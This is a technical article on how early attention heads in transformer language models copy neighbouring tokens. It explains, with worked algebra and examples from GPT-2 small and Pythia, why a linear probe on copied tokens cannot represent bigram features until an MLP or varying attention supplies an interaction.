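# Previous-token and local-context attention heads as builders of early n-gram features

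## How an attention head copies a neighbouring token

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, or token, from the tokens before it. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward network, the MLP, which applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. At every position, some heads in the early layers fetch information about the previous token, the last few tokens, or a nearby punctuation mark and add it to the vector for the current token. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, connect this copying with how models come to represent two-word phrases. They have not settled whether the copying is enough to make a phrase readable in the vector or only delivers material that an MLP still has to combine.

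### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the tokenizer often splits the text in awkward places. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of "Harvard", which is a single token when a space comes before it but otherwise splits into "Har" and "vard". "Social security" is two tokens, each a word, but the pair means something that neither word means alone. In both cases the model has to combine the tokens to represent the whole word or phrase.

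Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that vocabulary entry), and every head and MLP then adds its output. Much of the evidence on this subject comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, in which the vector has 768 numbers.

The name and this way of looking at the vector come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They stress that the stream does no processing itself. Components read from it with a linear map and write to it by addition, so the embedding of "security" stays in the sum unless a later component writes its negative. Each head works in a small part of the space, typically 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to directions that hardly overlap. The vector at "security" can therefore hold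 information about both "security" and "social". Elhage and colleagues dislike calling these vectors "embeddings" because much of the space may hold information about other tokens.

### One head in formulas

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$, as a row vector, and let $t$ be the current position. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head computes

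$$a_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_t\, W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad h_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\; x_j W_{OV}.$$

The first formula gives the attention weights. For every position $j$ up to and including $t$, the matrix $W_{QK}$ gives a score for the pair $(x_t, x_j)$, and the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. ($d_k$ is the width of the head, 64 in GPT-2 small.) This is the QK circuit, which determines which positions the head reads from. The second formula gives the vector that the head writes at position $t$. It multiplies each source vector by $W_{OV}$, weights the results by attention and adds them up. This is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes, given where it attends. Both formulas omit the layer normalization step that first rescales each $x_j$.

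$W_{OV}$ is the product of two thin matrices, one mapping into the head's 64 dimensions and one mapping back out to 768, so a single head can carry at most 64 dimensions of information about the source token. Elhage and colleagues note that if the attention weights are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of its inputs. Apart from layer normalization, the softmax is the head's only source of nonlinearity.

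### "Social security", step by step

In a ten-token text that ends in "social security", "social" is at position 9 and "security" is at position 10. GPT-2 adds a position vector $p_t$ to each token's embedding, so layer 0 receives $x_9 = e_{\text{social}} + p_9$ and $x_{10} = e_{\text{security}} + p_{10}$.

At position 10 the head scores all ten positions. Suppose that position 9 gets a score 5 units above each of the other nine (an invented number, but a convenient one). Since $e^5 \approx 148$, the softmax gives position 9 a weight of $148/(148+9) \approx 0.94$ and splits the remaining 0.06 among the rest. The head then multiplies $x_9$ by $W_{OV}$, scales the result by 0.94 and adds it to the stream at "security". Once all the heads of layer 0 have written, the vector there is

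$$e_{\text{security}} + p_{10} + 0.94\,(e_{\text{social}} + p_9)\,W_{OV} + \text{a small remainder} + \text{the other heads' outputs}.$$

"Copying" is a slightly loose word, because $W_{OV}$ can transform the earlier token's embedding. If $W_{OV}$ were the identity matrix and the attention weight were exactly 1, the token part of the sum would be $e_{\text{security}} + e_{\text{social}}$ for both "social security" and "security social". The transformation can distinguish the two orders by putting the earlier token into separate directions that represent "the previous token was *social*" rather than "the current token is *social*".

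The head can copy "social" without any information about the phrase "social security". It writes nearly the same vector at "worker" in "social worker", and the embedding of "security" is the same in "national security", so none of the terms above is specific to the pair. The pair can still affect the result through the attention weight, which depends on both tokens, and through layer normalization. The effect through the attention weight is small when a previous-token head's weight hardly varies.

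### Previous-token heads and local-context heads

A previous-token head is one that puts most of its attention on position $t-1$. The usual score for it is the average of that one attention weight over many texts and positions:

$$S = \text{mean of } a_{t,\,t-1}.$$

The previous-token score runs from 0 to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over 100 positions would score 0.01 at the last of them. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses a version of the score on synthetic sequences that end in two tokens [A][B], averaging the attention from [B] back to [A]. Such tests often use random tokens, because without familiar phrases in the input, a high score has to come from position. A previous-token head can also be recognised in a heatmap with the attending position as the row and the attended position as the column, where it appears as an unbroken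 diagonal line directly below the main one. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) picks out head 0 of layer 0 this way in its example.

The score has no natural cut-off. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) give the label to the ten top-scoring heads in GPT-2 small, except those that already have another label. The score also covers only the QK half of the head. A head can attend to a token but move almost nothing from it if the value vector, the compressed version of the source that the head carries, is short. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads often attend to some default token in this way, so they preferred to plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector.

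Many early heads attend less precisely to a fixed distance. In a two-layer model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and less to the current token and the one two back. The term "local-context head" covers heads that spread their attention over the last few tokens and heads that attend to a nearby delimiter, such as a comma or a line break.

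A decomposition by Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, puts these heads on one scale. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small he approximates each attention weight as a product of two factors, divided by a normalizing sum:

$$a_{t,j} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_{t,j}\cdot \text{content}_{t,j}}{\sum_{k \le t} \text{pos}_{t,k}\cdot \text{content}_{t,k}}.$$

The positional factor, or kernel, is the attention pattern the head would have if all the tokens were identical. The content factor raises or lowers it depending on which token is at $j$. Gibson finds three kernel shapes among the layer-0 heads: local, concentrated on nearby positions; slowly decaying; and roughly uniform over the whole text. A previous-token head is the limiting case in which nearly all of the kernel is at $t-1$, while a delimiter head requires a content factor that is large for punctuation. Gibson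 reports good accuracy for the approximation on six of the slowly decaying heads, where it typically misplaces about 5% of the attention, but gives no such figures for the local heads.

When a phrase's word order matters, a head that averages over several tokens leaves a much poorer record of it than a sharp previous-token head does. The averaging head applies the same $W_{OV}$ to every source, so it writes the token one back and the token two back into the same directions, with only their weights differing, say 0.5 and 0.2. Swapping the two tokens changes only these coefficients.

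### How a head finds position t−1

A head can locate the previous token only by using the positional encoding, which the formulas so far leave out. There are three common kinds of positional encoding.

GPT-2 learns a vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token embedding. Elhage and colleagues explain how a head can use these vectors to find relative position. If the vectors behave like sine waves, a shift by one place amounts to a rotation, and $W_{QK}$ can contain that rotation, so that the query at any $t$ matches the key at $t-1$. As a side effect, the head may copy the position vector $p_{t-1}$ along with the token.

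Llama and Pythia use rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of dimensions in the queries and keys instead of adding anything to the residual stream. The rotation angles are proportional to token position, so the positional part of the attention score depends only on the distance between tokens. The fastest pair normally turns one radian per token. If a head tunes this pair to distance one, the match is full there and falls to $\cos(1) \approx 0.54$ of that at distances zero and two. The match is also nearly full at distance seven, so the head needs other fast pairs to favour distance one. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) reports that purely positional heads in Google's Gemma 7B rely mostly on these high frequencies, and shows a previous-token head in the model's first layer.

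ALiBi, the third kind, lowers each score by a penalty that grows linearly with distance. The penalty is smallest at the current token, so ALiBi alone produces a local-context head, and the head needs something else to single out $t-1$.

### What the first MLP receives

In GPT-2 and Llama the two halves of a layer run one after the other. The heads write to the stream, and the MLP then takes the updated stream as its input; *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) sets out GPT-2's forward pass as an algorithm in this order. Pythia, a family of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, runs them side by side. With $A$ for attention and $M$ for the MLP, the stream after the layer is

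$$\text{sequential: } x + A(x) + M\big(x + A(x)\big), \qquad \text{parallel: } x + A(x) + M(x).$$

*Pythia* (2023) says that the parallel form makes training more efficient and does not harm performance, but it makes a large difference for phrase features. In GPT-2, the layer 0 MLP receives the vector worked out above, which already includes "social", so it can combine the two words immediately. In Pythia, that MLP receives only the embedding of "security", regardless of the preceding word. Gurnee and colleagues note this in a footnote and exclude layer 0 from their search for phrase neurons.

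A claim about "the first layer" therefore does not carry over from one model family to the other. Because of the parallel design, the residual stream after layer 0 of Pythia contains copied tokens that no MLP has processed, so it is a good place to study what copying achieves on its own.

### Two meanings of "bigram"

The literature uses "bigram" both for a feature and for a prediction, and the two have little to do with each other.

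A bigram prediction is a guess at the next token from the current token alone. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers, just an embedding followed by a map to output scores, can only make bigram predictions, and that at best it approximates how often each token follows each other token. Their example is "Obama" after "Barack". A bigram feature is a direction or neuron that signals that the previous token is A *and* the current token is B. Even if a model without layers makes good bigram predictions, it cannot have bigram features, because it doesn't move information between positions.

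Even for features, the term "bigram" is used loosely. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) lists "bigram features" in the layer-0 attention of GPT-2 small, with the example "following 'S'". That description appears to specify only the previous token, so the feature would carry copied information about that token but not yet represent a phrase. Gurnee and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a neuron for the compound XY should fire on XY but not on X followed by something else or Y preceded by something else. From here on, "bigram feature" has that stricter sense.

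### Where the question comes from

Elhage and colleagues described the residual stream and the two circuits in their 2021 framework. They also showed previous-token heads at work in small models, where later "induction" heads use the copied token to continue repeated sequences. Those models had at most two layers and no MLPs, and Elhage and colleagues call the lack of MLPs a major weakness. Without MLPs, nothing in the models could combine the copied token with the current one in the way an MLP does.

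The second line of work began in 2022 with the proposal that neurons in early MLPs "de-tokenize", meaning that they turn the tokens of a split word or a phrase into a representation of the whole. One neuron behind the proposal fired on "ing" when the previous token was "Trend". The evidence was exploratory and didn't cover the attention heads that must have brought information about "Trend" to the neuron. A year later, Gurnee and colleagues took up the hypothesis and described the result as a pseudo-vocabulary, which could be as large as the set of all common short phrases.

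An attention head copies "social", and a later neuron may respond to "social security". A linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the model's internal vectors) can test which of them creates the phrase feature. If the head does, the probe should distinguish "social security" from both "social worker" and "national security" before any MLP has processed the copied token. If the head only makes "social" available for a later step to combine with "security", the probe should recover the two words separately but do worse on the combination until an MLP has received both as input.

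## What a linear probe can read from a sum of two tokens

A linear probe can pick out a single phrase, such as "social security", from a plain sum of its two tokens. So if a probe can pick out the phrase before any MLP has processed the copied token, that doesn't show that the attention head built a feature for it.

Take a previous-token head in layer 0 with a fixed attention weight $a$, and write A for the previous token and B for the current one. After the head has written, the residual stream at B is

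$$x_{AB} = e_B + a\,e_A W_{OV} + k,$$

where $k$ collects whatever stays the same when A and B change, such as the position vectors. A linear probe multiplies this vector by a list of weights $w$ and adds a constant. Multiplication distributes over the sum, so the probe's score splits in two:

$$s(AB) = \underbrace{a\,e_A W_{OV}\,w^{\top}}_{f(A)} + \underbrace{e_B\,w^{\top} + \text{constant}}_{g(B)}.$$

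Training the probe changes $w$, and therefore $f$ and $g$, but no choice of $w$ produces a term that depends on A and B jointly. Adding heads with fixed attention weights doesn't change this, because each one only adds another linear image of A to $f$ or of B to $g$. A local-context head adds similar terms for tokens further back.

### Reading the previous token

A probe for "the previous token is *social*" needs an $f$ that is high for "social" and low for everything else, and a $g$ that hardly varies. This works if the head writes to directions that the current token's embedding barely uses. In a toy stream with four coordinates, let the embeddings of "social" and "security" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), and let the head copy them to (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The vector at "security" in "social security" is (0, 1, 1, 0). A probe on the third coordinate gives 1 if the previous token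 is "social" and 0 otherwise, whatever the current token is.

A linear probe can still work when the two sets of directions overlap somewhat. Suppose $f$ is 1 for "social" and 0 otherwise, and the current token adds between −0.3 and 0.3. Positive examples then score at least 0.7 and negative ones at most 0.3. If the current token instead adds between −0.6 and 0.6, positive examples can score as low as 0.4 and negative ones as high as 0.6, so no threshold separates them for every token.

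*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) supports this account of position probes, though in recurrent networks. It trains probes on a network's final state to recover which number was at each of six positions in a sequence. The probes are nearly perfect for plain recurrent networks and less accurate at some positions for the more complex variants. The paper then builds such probes from a sum in which each item is tied to its position, without training them on the network's states.

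### Picking out a single pair

To detect the phrase "social security", let $f$ be 1 for "social" and 0 for other tokens, and let $g$ be 1 for "security" and 0 for other tokens. A pair's score is $f$ of its first token plus $g$ of its second. "Social security" scores 2, "social worker" and "national security" score 1 each, and "national worker" scores 0. A probe with a threshold of 1.5 therefore separates the phrase from every other pair in the vocabulary, even though the stream contains nothing specific to the phrase.

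Gurnee and colleagues warn that if a model represents "red" and "triangle" as two directions, a linear probe on their sum may appear to have found a "red triangle" feature, even though it is the probe's threshold that combines the two.

Whether copying makes a bigram feature "readable" depends on the standard. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two. A feature is *weakly* linearly represented if some direction gives every positive example a higher score than every negative one. It is linearly represented *with error ε* if some direction gives a score within ε of 1 on every positive example and within ε of 0 on every negative one. In the sum, "social security" meets the weak standard but not the second one for small ε, because half-matches, which contain only one of the two words, score midway between a full match and no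 match.

An attention head's value matrix is linear and can't apply a threshold, so a later head that reads along this probe's direction receives half as much signal from "social worker" as from "social security". Hänni and colleagues also prove that when two features are weakly represented, it can be impossible for a single MLP layer to make their logical AND linearly separable, because the gap between positives and negatives can be arbitrarily small. In this example, the gap is large enough for an MLP to compute the AND easily.

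### Crossed pairs

Consider next a class that contains "San Diego" and "Los Angeles" but excludes "San Angeles" and "Los Diego". For any additive score,

$$s(\text{San Diego}) + s(\text{Los Angeles}) = s(\text{San Angeles}) + s(\text{Los Diego}),$$

because both sides add up $f(\text{San})$, $f(\text{Los})$, $g(\text{Diego})$ and $g(\text{Angeles})$. Suppose a threshold $c$ separated the class from the rest. The left side would have to exceed $2c$ and the right side would have to fall below it, which is impossible. A larger residual stream wouldn't help, and neither would more heads or more training data for the probe.

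If a class has no crossed pairs of this kind, an additive score can always separate it, provided that $f$ and $g$ can take any values. B is a partner of A if the pair AB is in the class. Without a crossing, for any two first tokens, one's set of partners contains the other's. Let $f(A)$ be A's number of partners, and let $t(B)$ be the smallest such number among the first tokens that have B as a partner. Then AB is in the class exactly when $f(A) \ge t(B)$, so setting $g(B) = -t(B)$ gives the additive score $f(A) + g(B)$, which is at least zero exactly for pairs in the class.

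An additive probe can recognise every phrase on a list if all of them begin with "social". It fails on a list of two phrases that share no word, such as "social security" and "prime factors", if "social factors" and "prime security" count as negatives. For the same reason, it cannot represent a general feature for "these two tokens form a known phrase". Looking up an athlete's sport from a first name and a surname can pose the same problem, since each name may also belong to people who play other sports.

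The failure can go unnoticed in ordinary text because "Los Diego" hardly ever occurs there. A probe that gives 1 to each of the four city tokens gets the real examples right without any information about which halves belong together, so a researcher has to add the crossed pairs to the test set on purpose.

The four city names reproduce the XOR problem, a standard example of something a single linear layer can't do. The review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) explains the usual two-layer solution. The linear part of the first layer moves the four points to three points on a line, and the activation function then bends the line so that one cut can separate the classes. Elhage and colleagues found a similar problem in the output of one-layer models without MLPs, although there the parts multiply rather than add. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep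 … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

### The interaction contrast

To detect a joint effect without relying on a threshold, take two first tokens and two second tokens and compute

$$I = s(AB) - s(A'B) - s(AB') + s(A'B').$$

If $s$ is a sum $f + g$, each of the four terms $f(A)$, $f(A')$, $g(B)$ and $g(B')$ appears in $I$ once with a plus and once with a minus, so $I$ is exactly zero. The scores for "social security" and its three companions give $I = 2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$, although a threshold on the score separates the phrase from the other three without error.

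The same subtraction works on whole vectors. If the stream is a pure sum, then $x_{AB} - x_{A'B} - x_{AB'} + x_{A'B'}$ is zero in every coordinate, so it is zero for every linear probe and there is no need to train one. The constant $k$ cancels only if the four prompts have the same earlier text and put the pair at the same position.

The contrast also gives a lower limit on the error of a pure sum. A clean phrase feature would score 1, 0, 0, 0 on the four prompts, giving a contrast of 1. If a probe's scores are all within ε of these targets, its contrast is at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$. A sum has a contrast of zero, so ε must be at least ¼. The scores 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25 reach that limit. Copying alone can therefore never represent a pair with an error below ¼ by the strict standard of Hänni and colleagues, however well separated the two tokens are.

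Computing the contrast on a probe's probabilities instead of its raw scores can show an interaction that isn't in the scores. Many probes turn their score into a probability with the logistic function, which is nonlinear. For example, the raw scores 2, 1, 1 and 0 have a contrast of zero, as they should. Subtracting 1.5 from each score, multiplying by 4 and applying the logistic function gives probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.002, which have a contrast of 0.64. All of that interaction comes from the probe's logistic function.

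### What one neuron adds

An MLP neuron can supply the missing interaction. ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Both Gurnee and colleagues and Hänni and colleagues give the formula for a logical AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1).$$

Let $x$ be the signal for "the previous token is *social*" and $y$ the signal for "the current token is *security*".

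| Tokens | Sum $x + y$ | Neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 1 |
| social worker | 1 | 0 |
| national security | 1 | 0 |
| national worker | 0 | 0 |
| **Interaction contrast** | **0** | **1** |

The neuron then adds its activation times an output vector $u$ to the residual stream. Only "social security" gets a contribution along $u$. If $u$ points away from the directions that hold the separate tokens, the phrase has its own direction, and a linear reader no longer needs a threshold. Two such neurons also solve the city problem if one fires on "San Diego", the other fires on "Los Angeles", and both write to the same direction.

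A nonlinear function also needs a suitable bias. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y + 1)$ gives 3, 2, 2 and 1, with a contrast of zero, because all four inputs fall on the straight part of the function. The bend has to lie between the smallest and largest inputs. GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, and $\mathrm{GELU}(x + y - 1)$ gives about 0.84, 0, 0 and −0.16. Its contrast is 0.68 rather than the 1 that ReLU gives with the same bias, so the AND is weaker but still clearly present.

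The interaction is easiest to see in an MLP that uses multiplication. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, study "bilinear" layers, in which each neuron multiplies two linear readings of the same vector. The output in any chosen direction then has the form $x Q x^{\top}$ for a symmetric matrix $Q$. Insert a copied part $u_A$ and a current part $v_B$, so that $x = u_A + v_B$, and the product expands to

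$$u_A Q u_A^{\top} + v_B Q v_B^{\top} + 2\,u_A Q v_B^{\top}.$$

The contrast removes the first two terms and leaves $2(u_A - u_{A'})\,Q\,(v_B - v_{B'})^{\top}$, which a researcher can compute from the weights. Pearce and colleagues did a version of this in a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories. For one head, they ranked interactions between an earlier token, as transformed by the head's OV circuit, and the current token by how much each raised the probability of a quotation mark. Of the top 100, 99 paired a verb of speech such as "say" or "shout" with a comma or colon. Here the head brings in the verb and the MLP combines it with the punctuation, though the earlier token need not immediately precede the current one. Ordinary GPT-2 neurons don't allow such an exact calculation.

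### Interactions before the first MLP

The derivation assumed a fixed attention weight, but a real head's weight can vary with the pair. Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.9 on "social" when the current token is "security" but only 0.5 when it is "worker". If "social" contributes 1 to the score per unit of attention and "national" contributes nothing, the contrast is $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, even without an MLP. For a sharp previous-token head whose weight varies only between 0.92 and 0.95, the contrast is at most 0.03.

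At the extreme, a head could attend to the previous token only when the two tokens form a phrase, and to some default token otherwise. That head would compute the AND in its QK circuit. To find out how much of a measured contrast comes from the attention weights, a researcher can record the attention patterns in one run and hold them fixed in a second, as Elhage and colleagues describe. With the same fixed pattern on all four prompts, the attention weights can't contribute to the contrast.

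Layer normalization is the other exception. It shifts a vector to have mean zero and divides it by its standard deviation before applying learned scales. The normalization ahead of the layer 0 heads acts on each token separately, before any copying, so $f$ and $g$ can include it. The normalization ahead of GPT-2's first MLP acts on the sum, and its divisor depends on how the copied vector and the current embedding align, which is a property of the pair. If the divisor is 1 for "social security" and 1.25 for the other three pairs, the scores 2, 1, 1, 0 become 2, 0.8, 0.8, 0, and the contrast rises from zero to 0.4.

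Normalization can even let a linear probe separate the crossed pairs. After division by the pair's own divisor σ, a pair passes the threshold when $s > c\sigma$, so the four cities no longer share the same threshold on $s$. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) constructs a classifier for XOR from layer normalization and linear maps alone. Its weights are chosen for the purpose, so the construction does not show that a trained language model recognises phrases this way. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their framework, reasoning that it is a linear map up to a variable scaling. A researcher can avoid the question by taking the contrast on the residual stream before the next normalization.

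In Pythia, the layer 0 MLP runs in parallel with attention, so its output is part of $g(B)$, however nonlinear the MLP is. Any contrast in the raw stream after layer 0 must therefore come from attention weights that vary with the pair. In GPT-2, the contrast should be small after the layer 0 heads if their attention is nearly fixed, but it can increase sharply after the layer 0 MLP.

### Billions of pairs in 768 dimensions

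GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, or 3.3 million for each of its 768 dimensions. Copying needs only about 100,000 directions, one for each token as the current token and one for each as the previous token, and their sums cover every pair, including pairs that never occurred in training. Separate phrase features for even one pair in ten thousand would require about 250,000 directions.

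Neither number of features fits into 768 dimensions without overlap, so the model must store the features in superposition. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.04, so reading one feature picks up only a little of another. This interference grows with the number of features active together. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two cases. In *alternating interference*, one feature is present and the other absent, and a threshold works well for separating the strong signal from the weak one. In *simultaneous interference*, both are present, and it is much harder to distinguish two active features from one at double strength.

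Only one n-gram of a given length can end at a given position, so "social security" and "prime factors" can't both be present there and interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues add that a pair is a yes-or-no property with a sharp boundary, unlike "this text is in French", for which evidence accumulates gradually. They conclude that n-grams are unusually well suited to superposition.

An idealised construction in their appendix takes this to the limit, with any number $n$ of mutually exclusive features in only two dimensions. It places the features at equal distances around a circle of radius α. To read feature $j$, it takes the inner product with $j$'s own vector, adds a negative bias $b$ and applies a ReLU. When feature $i$ is present, the inner product is

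$$\alpha^2 \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\,|i-j|}{n}\right).$$

The reader should get 1 for the feature itself and 0 for its nearest neighbours, which requires

$$\alpha^2\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

For five features, $\alpha^2 \approx 1.45$ and $b \approx -0.45$. The active feature's output is $1.45 - 0.45 = 1$, and its two neighbours' outputs are $0.45 - 0.45 = 0$. The two features on the far side come out negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so recovery is perfect.

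It fails as soon as the features stop being mutually exclusive. If features 1 and 3 are both active, each gets $1.45 - 1.17 - 0.45 = -0.17$, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 is absent but gets $0.45 + 0.45 - 0.45 = 0.45$, so the output loses both active features and includes a false one.

Packing more features onto the circle also requires a larger α² and a more negative bias. With a thousand features, α² is about 50,700 and the bias about −50,700, and the reading neuron has to recover a difference of 1 between numbers of that size. Hundreds of dimensions leave far more room than two, but Gurnee and colleagues still expect a trace of this pattern in real neurons that detect n-grams, in the form of large input weights and strongly negative biases. They note that the construction uses one reading neuron per feature, so it describes how a stream can store many features but not how a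 smaller number of neurons can compute them.

### Computing many pairs with few neurons

The first MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, too few to give every phrase its own. Hänni and colleagues show how different outputs can share neurons in a task called universal AND. The task is to compute the AND of every pair of many yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are active at once. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trains small networks on the task, identifies the number of neurons as the bottleneck. For bigrams, the inputs are the roughly 100,000 statements of the form "the previous token is A" or "the current token is B", and exactly two are true at any position.

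In this construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two inputs in its subset are active. A linear probe can detect "social security" by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both "social" and "security". If each subset holds a tenth of the inputs, about 1% of the 3,072 neurons, or 31, contain both words, and all of them fire on the phrase. On "social worker", only the neurons that also include "worker" fire, about 3 of the 31, so the average is 0.1 instead of 1. The average is also about 0.1 on "national security", and about 0.01 on "national worker". The expected contrast is $1 - 0.1 - 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.81$.

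Each of these neurons also fires on a huge number of unrelated pairs, and the compound-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in Pythia behave similarly. The example is also favorable because it assumes that the inputs arrive without interference. Since 0.1 is only an average, some of the billions of pairs will do much worse.

Exact results on how far sharing can go don't yet translate into a number for GPT-2. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that computing with features takes more dimensions than storing them. With a fixed number of features active at once, the dimensions needed for storage grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. For computation, *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a network of fixed depth and precision needs a width of at least roughly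 the square root of the number of ANDs, if different settings of its weights must be able to produce any ordered list of them. Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to that whole family of tasks, not to a single specialised network. The universal-AND construction is also hard to apply, because for a million inputs that arrive without interference, one logarithmic factor in its width is already about 25 billion.

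Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with *random* weights already makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable along some direction, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. Shi and colleagues conclude that a successful probe for an AND may detect a function that was available before training. A probe on a trained MLP therefore needs to be compared with a probe on the same MLP with random weights. Even a clear advantage over that control doesn't show that any later component reads the phrase direction.

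## Evidence from weights and attention patterns

An attention head can help recognise a pair of tokens before any MLP acts on them, but only if its attention weight depends on both tokens. Some heads in layer 0 of GPT-2 small attend more to an earlier token when it forms a familiar word or name with the current one, and they also attend more to nearby positions. Both tendencies are visible in the weights, without running the model on any text.

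### Six terms in an attention score

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, multiplied out the score that a layer-0 head of GPT-2 small gives to an earlier position. With $e_t$ for the token embedding, $p_t$ for the position vector and $\sigma_t$ for the standard deviation in layer normalization, the score for position $j$ has six terms:

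$$s_{t,j} = \frac{e_t W e_j^{\top} + p_t W p_j^{\top} + p_t W e_j^{\top} + e_t W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_t\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^{\top} + b\,p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}.$$

$W$ is the head's $W_{QK}$ with the fixed parts of layer normalization multiplied in, and $b$ is a row vector that comes from the bias on the head's queries. The bias on the keys adds the same amount to every score at position $t$, so it doesn't change the softmax output. The head divides the total by 8 before applying the softmax.

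The term $e_t W e_j^{\top}$ measures token affinity, which is how strongly the current token draws the head's attention to the earlier token, whatever their positions. The terms $p_t W p_j^{\top}$ and $b\,p_j^{\top}$ depend only on positions. The term $b\,e_j^{\top}$ raises or lowers the attention to an earlier token regardless of the current one. The remaining two terms each combine one token with one position.

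Kamoda and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured how much the attention distribution changed. In heads 1 and 7, removing token affinity, the two position terms or $b\,e_j^{\top}$ had large effects, while removing the two mixed terms had smaller ones. In head 7, $b\,e_j^{\top}$ has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so rare tokens attract more attention. That would suit a head that collects the pieces of names and unusual words, but the correlation alone doesn't show that head 7 does this.

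### Which token goes with "iens"

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens". Kamoda and colleagues fixed "iens" as the current token and computed its affinity with every vocabulary entry as the earlier token. In heads 4 and 7, "sap" with a leading space ranked first. In head 7, "Al" ranked second, which gives "Aliens". For "tarian", "Liber" ranked first in head 4.

The pattern extends to pairs of whole words. In head 7, "Korea" has its highest affinity with "North" and its third highest with "South". "Einstein" has a high affinity with "Albert", and the top seven words for "chloride" include "aluminum", "copper", "vinyl" and "sodium". These examples are hand-picked, and a matrix with billions of entries will contain some striking pairs by chance.

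Kamoda and colleagues tested this systematically. For each current token, they checked whether high affinity picks out the tokens that precede it in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They scored each of the twelve heads by AUROC, which is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, and averaged the scores over all current tokens. Head 7 had the highest average, 0.88. Roughly, this means that a preceding token drawn from the text has a higher affinity than a randomly chosen competitor 88% of the time.

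The affinities of heads 1 and 5 are unsuited to joining tokens. Head 1 gives its highest scores to earlier copies of the current token, which show up as a bright diagonal in a heatmap of its affinities. This directs attention from "iens" to another "iens" rather than to "sap". Head 1's AUROC is 0.40 and head 5's is 0.29. One identical token out of 50,257 could hardly lower the AUROC that far below 0.5, so these heads must also rank many other unlikely predecessors highly, perhaps tokens whose embeddings resemble the current one.

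### Why nearby tokens win

A strong affinity between "sap" and "iens" is not enough for detokenization, because the head must also respond more strongly to a nearby "sap" than to one three hundred tokens back. The two position terms favor nearby tokens in different ways.

The term $b\,p_j^{\top}$ rises almost linearly with $j$. On its own that would favour the end of the text, but a GPT-2 head can't attend to later tokens, so the highest remaining values belong to the most recent positions. The effect resembles ALiBi, except that GPT-2 learned it. The term $p_t W p_j^{\top}$ oscillates and is also high near the current token. The softmax almost eliminates its more distant peaks, and attention concentrates on the last few positions.

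Kamoda and colleagues compared this prediction, which comes from the weights alone, with the model's attention at position 500 on real text. The prediction matches well for head 7 but not for head 1. Head 1's position terms predict that it attends to the current token, but they vary only between about −40 and 0, while its token affinities range from −47 to 127 and outweigh them.

The first position in a text is an exception because its position vector has an unusually large variance, which makes $\sigma_j$ large there. The score before division is negative, so dividing it by a large $\sigma_j$ brings it close to zero, above the scores of most other positions. Kamoda and colleagues suggest that this makes the first token a default target for attention when there is no better one. In long texts, nearby tokens score higher than the first token.

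### Two rankings of the same twelve heads

Gibson uses a different method, classifying these heads mainly by the shape of their positional kernels. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last five tokens, and he calls them detokenization heads. Heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have kernels that decay slowly, over about fifty tokens. Heads 1 and 5 attend almost entirely to duplicates of the current token, and he leaves head 11 unassigned.

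| Head | AUROC against corpus bigrams | Gibson's description |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | last five tokens |
| 11 | 0.81 | unassigned |
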